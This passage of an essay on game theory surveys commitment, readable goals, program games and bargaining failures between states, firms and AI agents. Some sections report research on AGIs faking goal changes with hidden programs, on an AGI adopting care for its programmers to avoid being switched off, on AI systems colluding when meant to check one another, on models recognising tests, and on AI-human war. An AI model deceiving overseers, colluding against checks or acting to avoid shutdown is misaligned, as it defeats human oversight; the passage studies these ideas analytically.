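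Huck and Oechssler doubt that proposers can usually recognise these responders, since every responder has reason to imitate them. They show that the taste can spread even if nobody can see it, as long as groups are small. Suppose ten people each offer 0.1 to each of the others, and only one is vengeful. The vengeful person loses 0.9 by rejecting nine offers, but each of the others loses 1.9 from having an offer rejected, so the vengeful person ends up ahead of them. With these numbers, the taste spreads in any group of fewer than 20. Once about half the group has it, everyone makes fair offers for fear of rejection. Larger groups may never reach that point.

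*Reciprocity* models people with evolving preferences who play both the ultimatum game and a game in which the recipient can't refuse. It finds that they develop a strong preference for returning fair and unfair treatment in kind, even though a preference that helps in one game may be useless in another.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published a more general analysis in 2007. They asked which outcomes are stable, meaning that a few newcomers with different preferences could not do better than the existing population and displace it. The answer depends on whether players always, sometimes or never see each other's preferences.

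If agents can always read each other's goals, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning no other outcome gives the players a higher average payoff. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose everyone defects, and newcomers arrive who like to do whatever the other player does. They defect against defectors and get 1 like everyone else, but they can cooperate with each other and get 3, so they spread. A defector who arrived later would get only 1, because the others would recognise it and defect too.

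If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Cooperation can't last here, because a hidden defector in a population of cooperators gets a payoff of 5.

Suppose agents can read each other's goals only some of the time. If everyone cooperates unless they recognise a defector, which they do with probability p, a defector gets 5 − 4p on average. This is less than the cooperators' 3 only if p is above 50 percent. Much rarer recognition can still break up mutual defection. Suppose newcomers join a population of defectors and defect unless they recognise one of their own kind, which they do in 10 percent of their meetings with each other. They average 1.29 in those meetings, while the defectors around them get 1.

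Dekel and colleagues found that inefficient equilibria of this kind may be unstable no matter how rarely players see each other's preferences, provided that they see them perfectly when they do. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if players get only an almost uninformative signal of each other's preferences, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone, is stable no matter how often they get that signal. An occasional clear view of others' goals can therefore destabilize an equilibrium that would remain stable under a constant but faint one.

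### The rewards of visible honesty

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argues that someone known to blush when lying has a great advantage in situations that require trust. He means cases where people gain by committing to do something that will look unattractive later. Others can believe such a promise from someone whose conscience is visible to them, but not from a purely selfish person.

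Gauthier made a similar argument about people who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return. He thought people could read each other's dispositions only in part, and that the disposition to cooperate in this way would benefit those who had it if others could read it well enough.

For example, suppose people meet at random to play the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Two honest people recognise each other and cooperate 80 percent of the time. A dishonest person fools an honest one 20 percent of the time. In all other cases, both players defect. If half the population is honest, honest people average a payoff of 1.7 and dishonest people 1.4. If only a tenth is honest, honest people average 0.98 and dishonest people 1.08, because honest people meet too few honest partners to make up for their losses to dishonest ones. With these numbers, honest people do better only if they make up more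 than a fifth of the population. They could do well at a smaller share if they could choose their partners.

Cheats also gain from looking honest. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the ability to read others and the ability to mislead them. It cites Frank's later argument that people should put more effort into scrutiny when cheats can harm them more. By the same logic, cheats should put more effort into deception when they can gain more by cheating. The two abilities may keep pace, or one may pull ahead, so visible honesty may not remain an advantage.

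### Machines that rewrite their own goals

Software may one day be able to change its goals directly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI would often have reason to do so. Its utility function is a numerical description of everything it cares about. They expect an AGI to change this function if three conditions hold:

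- It expects to do better by its present goals if it changes them.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

An AGI far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't meet the second condition and would probably keep its goals as they were.

The most obvious reason for an agent to change its goals is to make its promises credible. The rising state in the preventive war example could have kept the peace by giving itself a strong and visible dislike of breaking promises. Miller and colleagues note that this would put pressure on other agents to do the same, because if agents can easily make themselves honest, others will suspect one that doesn't. Reputation would also matter less, because an agent that had broken its word could win back trust by rewriting its goals.

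However, visible honesty can hurt an agent that has something to hide. Miller and colleagues describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one. If it can't tell which it faces, it raids the fields instead. Suppose the defender loses 1 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. If the attacker knows that the defender can lie, it ignores what the defender says and raids, so the defender loses 1. If the defender visibly can't lie, unravelling reveals a weak castle, because a defender with a strong one would say so. The defender then loses 10 half the time, or 5 on average.

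An agent could also change its goals to get a better deal. If two agents have to divide $100 or get nothing, one that visibly couldn't bear to take less than $80 would probably get $80. Two such agents would get nothing if they met. Suppose that ordinary agents split equally with each other and accept $20 from demanding ones. Being demanding then pays better until 60 percent of agents are demanding. At that point, 36 percent of meetings end without a deal, and the average agent gets $32 instead of $50.

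Dekel and colleagues would not count this mix as stable, because newcomers with more elaborate preferences could disrupt it. For example, an agent that gave in to demanding agents but demanded $80 from ordinary ones would average $44.

A population in which everyone visibly refused less than half would do much better. Its members would always split equally, and an agent that demanded $80 would get nothing. But ordinary agents would do just as well in this population, so nothing would keep their numbers down. If they grew to more than 62.5 percent of it, agents would again gain by demanding $80.

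Like the owner with a secret contract, an AGI would do best if it could fake the change. It might hide a program that later restored its old goals. Other agents would look for such tricks, and Miller and colleagues expect that the AGI would too, since after the change it would no longer want its old goals back. It could also mislead others by really changing its goals. In one of their examples, an AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies, so it gives itself a visible hatred of green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

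Changing goals is risky even for an agent that does it willingly. Suppose an AGI that wants paperclips joins one that wants thumbtacks, and they agree to value both objects equally. A third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AGI now hates the paperclips it originally wanted, even though each change seemed worthwhile when it made it. It could have prevented this by ruling out any later change that was bad by its original goals.

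The argument relies on examples like these, without a formal model or experiments. It also assumes that an AGI knows its own goals well enough to edit them and can prove to others what its new goals are.

### Reading an agent's whole history

One proposed answer is to read an agent's present goals and also its history, including its earlier versions and the goals of whoever created it. Others could then treat it as if it still had the goals it started with. Suppose B sees that last week A changed its goals so that it needed $80, in order to get a better deal. B could offer $50 and refuse to go higher. A would turn this down and both would get nothing, but if A had foreseen B's response, it would have had no reason to change its goals.

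B has to be willing to give up the $20 it could still get, so it needs a credible commitment of its own. Fershtman and Judd consider a similar commitment, in which the rival's owner orders the manager to make exactly 20 units whatever happens. The first owner can then no longer push the rival into making less, and rewarding sales as before would lower the first firm's profit from 400 to 364. But they add that owners would not want to give such a rigid order when demand or costs are uncertain, because the manager could not adapt.

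B also has to decide which of A's goals are original. A taste for revenge that evolved because it won fair offers has a strategic origin, even though nobody adopted it on purpose. If B discounts that taste, it should also discount much of the human sense of fairness, but if B accepts it, A can get the same advantage by selecting for the taste. Fershtman and Judd note that owners who want aggressive advertising can hire people already inclined to advertise aggressively. B would find nothing suspicious in these managers' histories, because they have had the same inclination all their lives.

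B could instead look at the goals of whoever chose the manager. But Fershtman and Judd say that their "owner" may also be an employee whom someone else pays to maximise profit. B has to decide how far back to look, and each side will prefer the answer that suits it. Two states could agree on every fact about each other's past and still disagree about whether a government's real goals are the ones it was founded with or the ones its schools taught a generation later.

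A mistake about why an agent's goals changed can cause a fight. In the $100 example with even odds, suppose A's cost of war has fallen from $20 to $5 because its people have come to care more about the territory. B thinks A's government encouraged this to improve its bargaining position, so B offers $31, based on A's old cost. A now needs more than $45 to accept, so it fights. B expects $30 from the fight but could have kept $54 by offering $46.

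Ignoring every adopted goal would also remove the reason to adopt good ones. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AGI that gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't switch it off. If the programmers still treated it as a pure paperclip maximiser, it would gain nothing by coming to care about them. A better rule might respect changes that leave others better off and discount those that only extract more from them. This requires a baseline for what each side would otherwise have received. Miller and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what separates an agent that insists on $80 from one that insists on $50, or from a barista who won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95.

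An agent's history can also be forged. In one story, an AGI worries that its past self may have planted false memories to hide a way of restoring its old goals. If an agent can't trust its own record, a rival has even less reason to trust it.

### When visible goals become gentler or harsher

Fershtman and Judd's two cases suggest how states might behave. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, decisions to arm are complements, meaning that each state has more reason to arm if it expects its rival to. A state with an arming cost of 0.03 would arm whatever its rival did. If the rival could see this, it would arm too, and the state would lose 0.03. If the state visibly came to dislike weapons, a peaceful rival could stay unarmed, and the state would lose nothing. When states mostly fear each other, having goals that rivals can read gives them a reason to become more peaceful.

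In Chicken, where challenges are substitutes, having readable goals gives agents a reason to become more aggressive. Two ordinary states that each challenged 20 percent of the time each lost 0.2 on average. If one became visibly eager to challenge, the other would hold back and the eager one would gain 1. If both became visibly eager, each would lose 5.

The number of agents matters too, though theorists disagree about how. Fershtman and Judd find that owners go back to rewarding only profit as the number of firms grows, because one firm's contract then has little effect on the others. Miller and colleagues expect AGIs in fierce competition to give up almost all their original goals. In their example, each AGI meets one other at random every day, and the two can reliably cooperate only if each one's goals show that it will cooperate. Each responds to the other's goals no matter how many other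 AGIs there are. An AGI that devotes more of its utility function to being a good partner gets more resources, and one that falls slightly behind dies.

These AGIs would cooperate, but would care about little besides surviving and influencing each other. They might all be worse off, by their original standards, than if they had agreed to limit changes to their goals. Readable goals would make such an agreement easier to police, but Miller and colleagues note that an AGI could still cheat by making a change that only its neighbour could see.

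## How accurate must the reading be?

Most of the examples so far assume that agents read each other without error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied games in which one player commits to an action and the other sees it before responding. The first player often gains by moving first, but Bagwell found that even a slight chance of the second player seeing the wrong action eliminates this advantage.

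### Commitments seen through noise

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs from Bagwell's example. They could describe two firms, A and B, that each build a large or a small factory (A's payoff comes first):

| | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| A builds large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A builds small | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more from a small factory than from a large one. B does better with whichever size A doesn't build. If they build at the same time, A builds small, B builds large and each gets 4. If A builds first and B can see the result, A builds large, B builds small and A gets 5.

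Now suppose B relies on a report about A's factory that is right 99 percent of the time. If B is sure that A builds large, it will treat a report of a small factory as a mistake and build small anyway. But then A can build small without B responding, and get 6 instead of 5. So "A builds large and B builds small" is no longer an equilibrium. If neither firm chooses at random, the only equilibrium is the one in which A builds small and B builds large whatever the report says, so a 1 percent error rate eliminates A's whole advantage.

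van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out random choices. His game also has an equilibrium with random choices that stays close to the original outcome when the noise is small. At 99 percent accuracy, A builds large 99 percent of the time. A report of a small factory is then as likely to be true as mistaken, so B can't dismiss it. B responds to about half of these reports by building large, which is just enough to stop A from building small more often.

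A's average payoff in this equilibrium falls slowly as the reports get worse:

| Accuracy of the report | A's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 4.50 |

Turocy shows that this equilibrium disappears if accuracy falls below 75 percent. A then gets 4, as if B had seen nothing. The equilibrium in which B ignores the report exists even at 99 percent accuracy, so the firms could still end up there.

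*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment with four versions of a similar game, each with a signal of different quality. Once players had gained experience, their behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

Other theorists have examined when the reply holds. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that, except for special payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives small amounts of noise. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, describes a case in which the reply fails: the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second player in a contest pay for a more precise signal and finds an equilibrium that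 fully preserves the value of commitment.

### Leaving a margin for error

A reader may also have to infer a commitment from a limited record. Suppose A builds factories in many towns and can commit to building large ones in a chosen share of them. B builds small if it thinks A's factory is at least 50 percent likely to be large. If B could read the commitment perfectly, A would commit to exactly 50 percent and get 5.5 on average, more than it would get by always building large.

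But suppose B has seen only five of A's factories and uses the share of large ones as its estimate. Half the time, fewer than three of the five will be large, so B will build large and A will average only 4.5. A does better by building large in about 85 percent of towns. B then misjudges A less than 3 percent of the time, and A averages about 5.1.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies games in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. It finds that a commitment that is ideal under perfect observation can be far from ideal when the other side has only a finite number of observations. The ideal commitment often gives the other side barely enough reason to respond well, so a small error in reading it can change the response. An agent may therefore have to promise more than the minimum if others read its promises imperfectly.

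### Rough readings of an opponent's resolve

A rough reading of an agent's goals can cause wars that would not have happened without it. In the earlier bargaining example, a weak B accepts 0.2 and a strong B fights unless it gets 0.45. A makes the low offer if it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. Suppose A can read which type B is, but the reading is sometimes wrong. The chance of war is then:

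| Accuracy of A's reading | If 60% of Bs are weak | If 40% of Bs are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 10% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When most Bs are weak, even a rough reading prevents many wars. When most Bs are strong, there would be no war without reading, but with a 90 percent accurate reading, A makes the low offer to any B that seems weak. This includes one in ten strong Bs, which then fight. A accepts this risk because its average payoff rises from 0.55 to about 0.63.

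A ignores readings that are less than 60 percent accurate. If 40 percent of Bs are weak, the chance of war peaks at almost 24 percent when accuracy is just above 60 percent, then falls as accuracy improves. Someone who only wanted to prevent war would prefer that A read B either very accurately or not at all.

### Reading only how similar the other agent is

The program games described earlier mostly assume that each program can read the other's full text. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked what happens if each agent sees only one number measuring how differently the two agents make the decision.

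In their example, two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each of them 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no larger than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, which each agent draws separately.

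If both players submit a threshold of 1, there is no gap, the error never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its own agent defects 20 percent of the time and the other agent defects 10 percent. The player gains 0.2 by defecting more often but loses 0.3 because the other agent cooperates less, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

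Players could still cooperate if the error were ten times larger, by making their thresholds ten times larger too. The amount at stake matters more, because a player would gain by lowering its threshold if mutual cooperation were worth less than 2.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. If the payoff from mutual cooperation is exactly 2 and the errors follow a bell curve, neither agent can cooperate more than half the time in equilibrium.

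Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem showing that, with the right measure of difference, agents can support the same outcomes as programs that read each other's full text. The measure can even be a single yes or no, but the one in their proof indicates whether both players submitted the agreed policies, so somebody has to read the policies accurately to produce it. The theorem shows that agents need to receive very little information, but not that a crude measure would be enough.

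Agents may also fail to learn this kind of cooperation. When the researchers trained two randomly initialized neural networks to respond as well as possible to each other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Networks that first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents later reached partial cooperation.

### Reading with some uncertainty

Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program a belief about which program it faces. For example, a program might believe that its opponent is 70 percent likely to be DUPOC and 30 percent likely to be a program that always defects. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, which the researchers call its caution. In this example, a program that would cooperate only with DUPOC cooperates if its caution is 60 percent, but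 not if it is 80 percent.

DUPOC is no longer safe from exploitation in this setting, because a vague belief may lead it to cooperate with a program that defects.

The researchers used the same eight programs as in their earlier simulations. Each program received 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 3 and the other received −1. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief about the opponent removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 48 percent corresponds to about 1.4 answers. The belief assigned higher probability to programs that resembled the real opponent, either in behaviour or in code.

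The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Belief based on how programs act | Belief based on their code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The change to full cooperation was abrupt. With 80 percent caution and beliefs based on how programs act, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended in full cooperation. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but populations above the thresholds did not settle there. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

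These thresholds should not be taken as estimates for real agents. With only eight programs and a fixed level of caution, a tiny change in beliefs can alter several programs' choices at once. The results also depend on one of the two assumptions about the unresolved pairings. Under the other, programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues warn that such cooperation would amount to collusion when AI systems are supposed to check one another.

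### Language models that learn how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. These six reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60 and 80 percent, some abruptly.

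Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 percent, in seven of ten trials, and stopped cooperating at higher scores. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

This cooperation has a different basis from cooperation in the threshold game, where a player that defected more often made its agent less similar to the other, and the other agent responded. Here the score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting could not change it. A model has a selfish reason to cooperate only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, because the choice does not cause the other agent to do anything.

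Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a new kind of equilibrium. Each agent assumes that if it changed its strategy, the other would make the same change with probability b. If both agents are cooperating in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, an agent that began to defect in 1 percent of games would gain an average of about 0.02 per game from its own defections and expect to lose about 0.03 × b from the other's. It therefore keeps cooperating if b is at least two thirds. If b is 0, the new equilibrium is the same as an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and both agents defect.

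Whether the score was meaningful had little effect on the models' behavior. They responded almost the same way whichever test the score came from, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone could easily exploit a real agent that responded this way by telling it that it was facing a near copy of itself.

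### Is this the agent that will act?

So far we have assumed that B reads the right agent, even if the reading is vague. But B might inspect a program that keeps A's promises, and A might then use a different one. B has to know that it was shown the real agent, not a decoy, and that this agent will make the decision.

The accuracy B needs depends on the stakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose B cooperates only if A's program passes its checks. A gets 5 if a decoy passes, 1 if B catches it, and 3 if A is honest. B must therefore catch at least half of all decoys to ensure that A does no worse by being honest.

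The reading can be less accurate in the earlier gunslinger example, where A gets $55 from a successful surprise attack, $30 from a fight after B has caught the decoy, and $50 from an honest split. B needs to catch only one decoy in five to deter A, because cheating gains A just $5 if it works and costs it $20 if it is caught.

These figures don't show how B could catch a decoy, and research on program games mostly assumes that B can. Software makes the problem harder because it is easy to copy. B may learn exactly what one copy would do by examining it, but not whether A has others or which one A will use.

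One solution is to have a third party trusted by both sides hold and run A's program, so that the program B reads is also the one that acts. As with smart contracts, this works only for actions that A can't take without the program.

B may also be able to test an agent without seeing its code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such tests can deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real situations. They note that this is already a concern with AI systems that recognise when they are being tested.

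### Reading AI systems today

Large neural networks are much harder to read than the programs in these models. They learn how to behave during training, so no line of their code specifies a goal. Duclaux and colleagues describe their programs as toys by comparison. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal calculations do, but say much work remains before their theory applies to realistic systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* lists methods for AI agents to reveal and verify private information among the work the foundation would like to fund.

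Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than the network. Kundu and colleagues had another model check each piece of reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Every model gave its own payoff as an important reason, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. At higher similarity scores, the models more often reasoned that similar agents would choose alike. These written reasons help to explain the models' choices, but they are a reliable guide to the models' goals only if they determined those choices.

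Language models may also read each other poorly. When the researchers asked models to judge their similarity to another model from its written reasoning, the models consistently rated themselves as highly similar. The models then cooperated more consistently than when they were given similarity scores from an outside source, but an agent that assumes others are like itself will misread those that are not.

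The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that war between people and AI systems is more likely because AI systems are hard to understand, so the two sides could disagree about who would win. Reading an AI system's goals would not settle that disagreement. People have little insight into how these systems would pursue their goals, tests of their abilities don't translate into odds of winning, and there has never been such a war to learn from.

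Goldstein accepts that this alone need not cause a war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But he expects them to analyse the evidence differently, and he thinks many people would be overconfident.

The more a fight costs, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still settle. In the $100 example, where a fight costs each side $20, suppose both think they have a 65 percent chance of winning. Each then values a fight at $45, so both would prefer an even split. If both think they have a 75 percent chance, each values a fight at $55, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They can settle as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140 percent. If a fight cost each side only $5, the limit would be 110 percent.

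## Which settlement would agents choose when several are possible?

Two sides that know each other's goals, agree on the odds of a fight and can make binding agreements still have to choose a deal. In the $100 example, where a fight is worth $30 to each, both sides prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting, but any extra money for one side comes from the other.

### A game of demands

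Suppose A and B each demand either $60 or $40. They make their demands at the same time and can't change them afterwards. If the demands add up to more than $100, they fight. If both demand $40, they share the remaining $20 equally. A's payoffs are:

| | B demands $60 | B demands $40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands $60 | 30 | 60 |
| A demands $40 | 40 | 50 |

Each player does best by demanding $40 if the other demands $60, and $60 if the other demands $40. The game is therefore a kind of Chicken. In one equilibrium A gets $60, and in another B does. The two players are in identical positions, so they can't tell which equilibrium to expect just from knowing each other's payoffs.

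In a third equilibrium, each player demands $60 half the time. Either demand then earns a player $45 on average, so neither gains by changing. They fight a quarter of the time, and each gets $5 less than from an equal split, even though neither has hidden anything about its goals, costs or strength.

The players have many more equilibria if they can demand any amount, as in a game John Nash published in 1953. Any two demands that add up to $100 and give each player at least $30 are an equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War* that it can also be an equilibrium for each player to demand everything. If B demands $100, A can avoid a fight only by taking nothing, so A prefers to fight, which is worth $30.

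The players could flip a coin that both can see and agree that A gets $60 if it lands heads and B gets $60 if it lands tails. Each would get $50 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. But A would prefer a coin that lands heads more often, so the players would have to agree on which coin to use.

### More deals to disagree about

The folk theorems show that many settlements are possible, which makes the choice harder because agents have more to disagree about. Players in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma have nothing to bargain over, but players who use readable programs can choose between mutual cooperation and lopsided deals, such as the earlier one that gives one player 4 and the other 1.5.

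Suppose A's program accepts only the deal that gives A 4, and B's accepts only the deal that gives B 4. Each program detects that the other accepts a different deal, so both defect and each player gets 1. They do no better than players who can't read each other. In the stag hunt over arming, by contrast, both states preferred the same equilibrium.

Clifton argues that better disclosure and stronger commitments don't remove this cause of conflict, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to. Stronger commitments may even make the problem worse.

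### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling described the problem in 1960. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know the least favourable price the other would accept. The first to make a firm offer gets the better deal, because the other can only accept it or lose the sale. But if they bargain by post and an offer binds its sender once signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the two prices are incompatible, there is no sale.

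In 1982, Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who can try to commit to a demand but may fail. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found in 2008 that if trying slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff, both sides try, and each demands the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. Baliga and Sjöström combine these ideas in a model where each side already holds part of the prize.

For example, suppose A and B hold $50 each, and an attempt to commit succeeds half the time. An uncommitted side would accept $30 rather than fight, so a committed opponent demands $70. If both succeed, they fight, and if neither does, they keep what they have. Before subtracting the cost of trying, A's average payoffs are:

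| | B tries to commit | B does not try |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit | 45 | 60 |
| A does not try | 40 | 50 |

If trying to commit costs less than $5, each side does better by trying, whether or not the other does, so both try and they fight a quarter of the time. If attempts succeeded 90 percent of the time and cost less than $1.80, both would still try, but they would fight 81 percent of the time and get about $34 each. If commitments never failed, trying would gain nothing against an opponent that also tried, so there would again be equilibria in which only one side tried.

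In this model, war can become more likely when it would be more destructive, because an uncommitted side will give up more to avoid it. Baliga and Sjöström show this for a version in which each side knows only its own cost of trying to commit. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $20, and attempts succeed half the time. If a fight is worth $30 to each side, 40 percent of sides try to commit and 4 percent of pairs fight. If a fight is worth only $10, a committed side can demand $90, so 67 percent try and 11 percent of pairs fight.

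Baliga and Sjöström give the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s as an example. Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts there to claim territory, not to start a war. Local commanders then clashed, and neither government felt able to back down.

The two sides in the model could avoid war by agreeing beforehand not to commit themselves. Baliga and Sjöström assume that they can't, because they follow Schelling in treating commitments as part of the bargaining. Agents with readable procedures might be able to make and verify such an agreement, but they would have to reach it before either had bound itself to anything else.

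### Programs that clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that programs can still clash even when each can see the other's commitment before it acts.

In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and the second slot is worth the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. A flexible program insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists. If each person thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, each does best to submit one that always insists, and they fail to meet.

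The programs could read each other, but each owner had to choose one without knowing which the other would choose. Each owner made the best choice given what they believed the other would do, and both beliefs were wrong. Reading each other's goals would not have corrected those beliefs, because the owners already knew each other's payoffs.

### The race to commit

An agent that expects this may try to commit itself first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents could race to do so. It considers agents that judge an action only by its expected consequences and ignore how they came to face the choice. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat, even one made only to exploit it.

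Which agent is "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, even if the rival acted later.

An agent can therefore gain by refusing to read the other's commitments. Suppose A and B can each either look at the other's commitments before making a demand or commit to demanding $60 without looking. If only B looks, it sees that A is committed to $60 and accepts $40. If both look, suppose they agree on $50 each. If neither looks, they fight. The payoffs are the same as in the original demand game, with refusing to look in place of demanding $60. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent refuses to look half the time, and they still fight a quarter of the time.

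Refusing to look benefits A only if B can read A's commitment. Hiding commitments would remove this advantage, but it would also prevent agents from making binding promises to each other.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make such reckless commitments. He accepts that they would weigh the benefits of learning more before they act, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others, so they may bind themselves when they know much less than they would like. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

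People seldom fight over threats of this kind, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is very reassuring. An AI system might commit itself by changing its own code, and might be less restrained than people are by concern for its reputation. He presents the argument as tentative and does not claim that disaster is likely. The race to commit first also weakens if agents learn of each other's commitments too late to adapt, since committing early then gives no advantage.

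### Agreeing on what is fair

Agents might avoid a clash by aiming for the same obvious settlement, which Schelling called a focal point. An equal split is an obvious choice in the $100 example because the two sides are in identical positions. When their positions differ, they need a rule for choosing a settlement, and game theorists have proposed several.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose a law prevents A from accepting more than $50 in a settlement, and a fight is still worth $30 to each. A can then gain at most $20 over fighting, and B at most $40. Nash's rule gives each side $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives B twice A's gain, so A gets about $43 and B gets about $57.

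Suppose A commits to refusing anything below its share under Nash's rule, and B commits to refusing anything below its share under the other rule. Their demands exceed $100 by less than $7, but they fight, and each gets $30. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that go to war because each has committed to punishing bullying, but they use these two different rules to decide what counts as bullying.

Mathematics alone is unlikely to settle which rule is right. Bigelow and Anbarci (1993), in *Non-dictatorial, Pareto-monotonic, cooperative bargaining*, considered four reasonable conditions: no other possible deal would be better for both sides, neither side does worse than without a deal, the result does not depend on the units used to measure payoffs, and the result responds in a consistent direction when the possible deals change. The only rules that meet all four give one side as much as possible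 and leave the other with no more than its minimum. Agents that reject such lopsided rules must give up one of the conditions, and they may disagree about which.

Clifton mentions a proposal by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different ideas of fairness. In one version, an agent sometimes accepts a demand it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other side to profit by making it. Suppose A thinks $50 each is fair and B demands $60. If A accepted two thirds of the time and otherwise fought, B would get $50 on average, so A accepts slightly less often. If B demands only $52, A can accept about 90 percent of the time. Small disagreements about fairness therefore cause fewer fights than if A always refused.

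The rule deters B only if B knows about it before making its demand. Suppose B gets $49 on average by demanding $60 from an A that follows the rule, and $60 from an A that simply gives in. B should then demand $60 if it thinks A is more than 9 percent likely to give in. With a stricter rule that cut B's average to $40, B would have to think A at least 50 percent likely to give in before demanding $60. But A would then have to fight two thirds of the time instead of about 37 percent.

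*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) and the discussion that followed it raise the objection to similar proposals that, although a policy can make threats irrational for anyone who knows about it, another agent may already have committed itself while expecting a different policy.

### Falling back on another round

Clifton suggests that agents could make layered commitments, in which they try a second way of bargaining if their first commitments clash, and a third if that fails too. These fallbacks could prevent a fight, but they also make a clash less harmful, which may encourage agents to demand more.

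Suppose that two demands of $60 lead to a second round of the same game instead of a fight. If the players choose the symmetric equilibrium in the second round, that round is worth $45 to each. Demanding $60 in the first round is then better than demanding $40 whatever the other player does, because even if the other player also demands $60, going on to the second round is worth $45, while giving way is worth only $40. Both players therefore demand $60 in the first round and fight a quarter of the time in the second. Adding more rounds of the same kind does not change this outcome.

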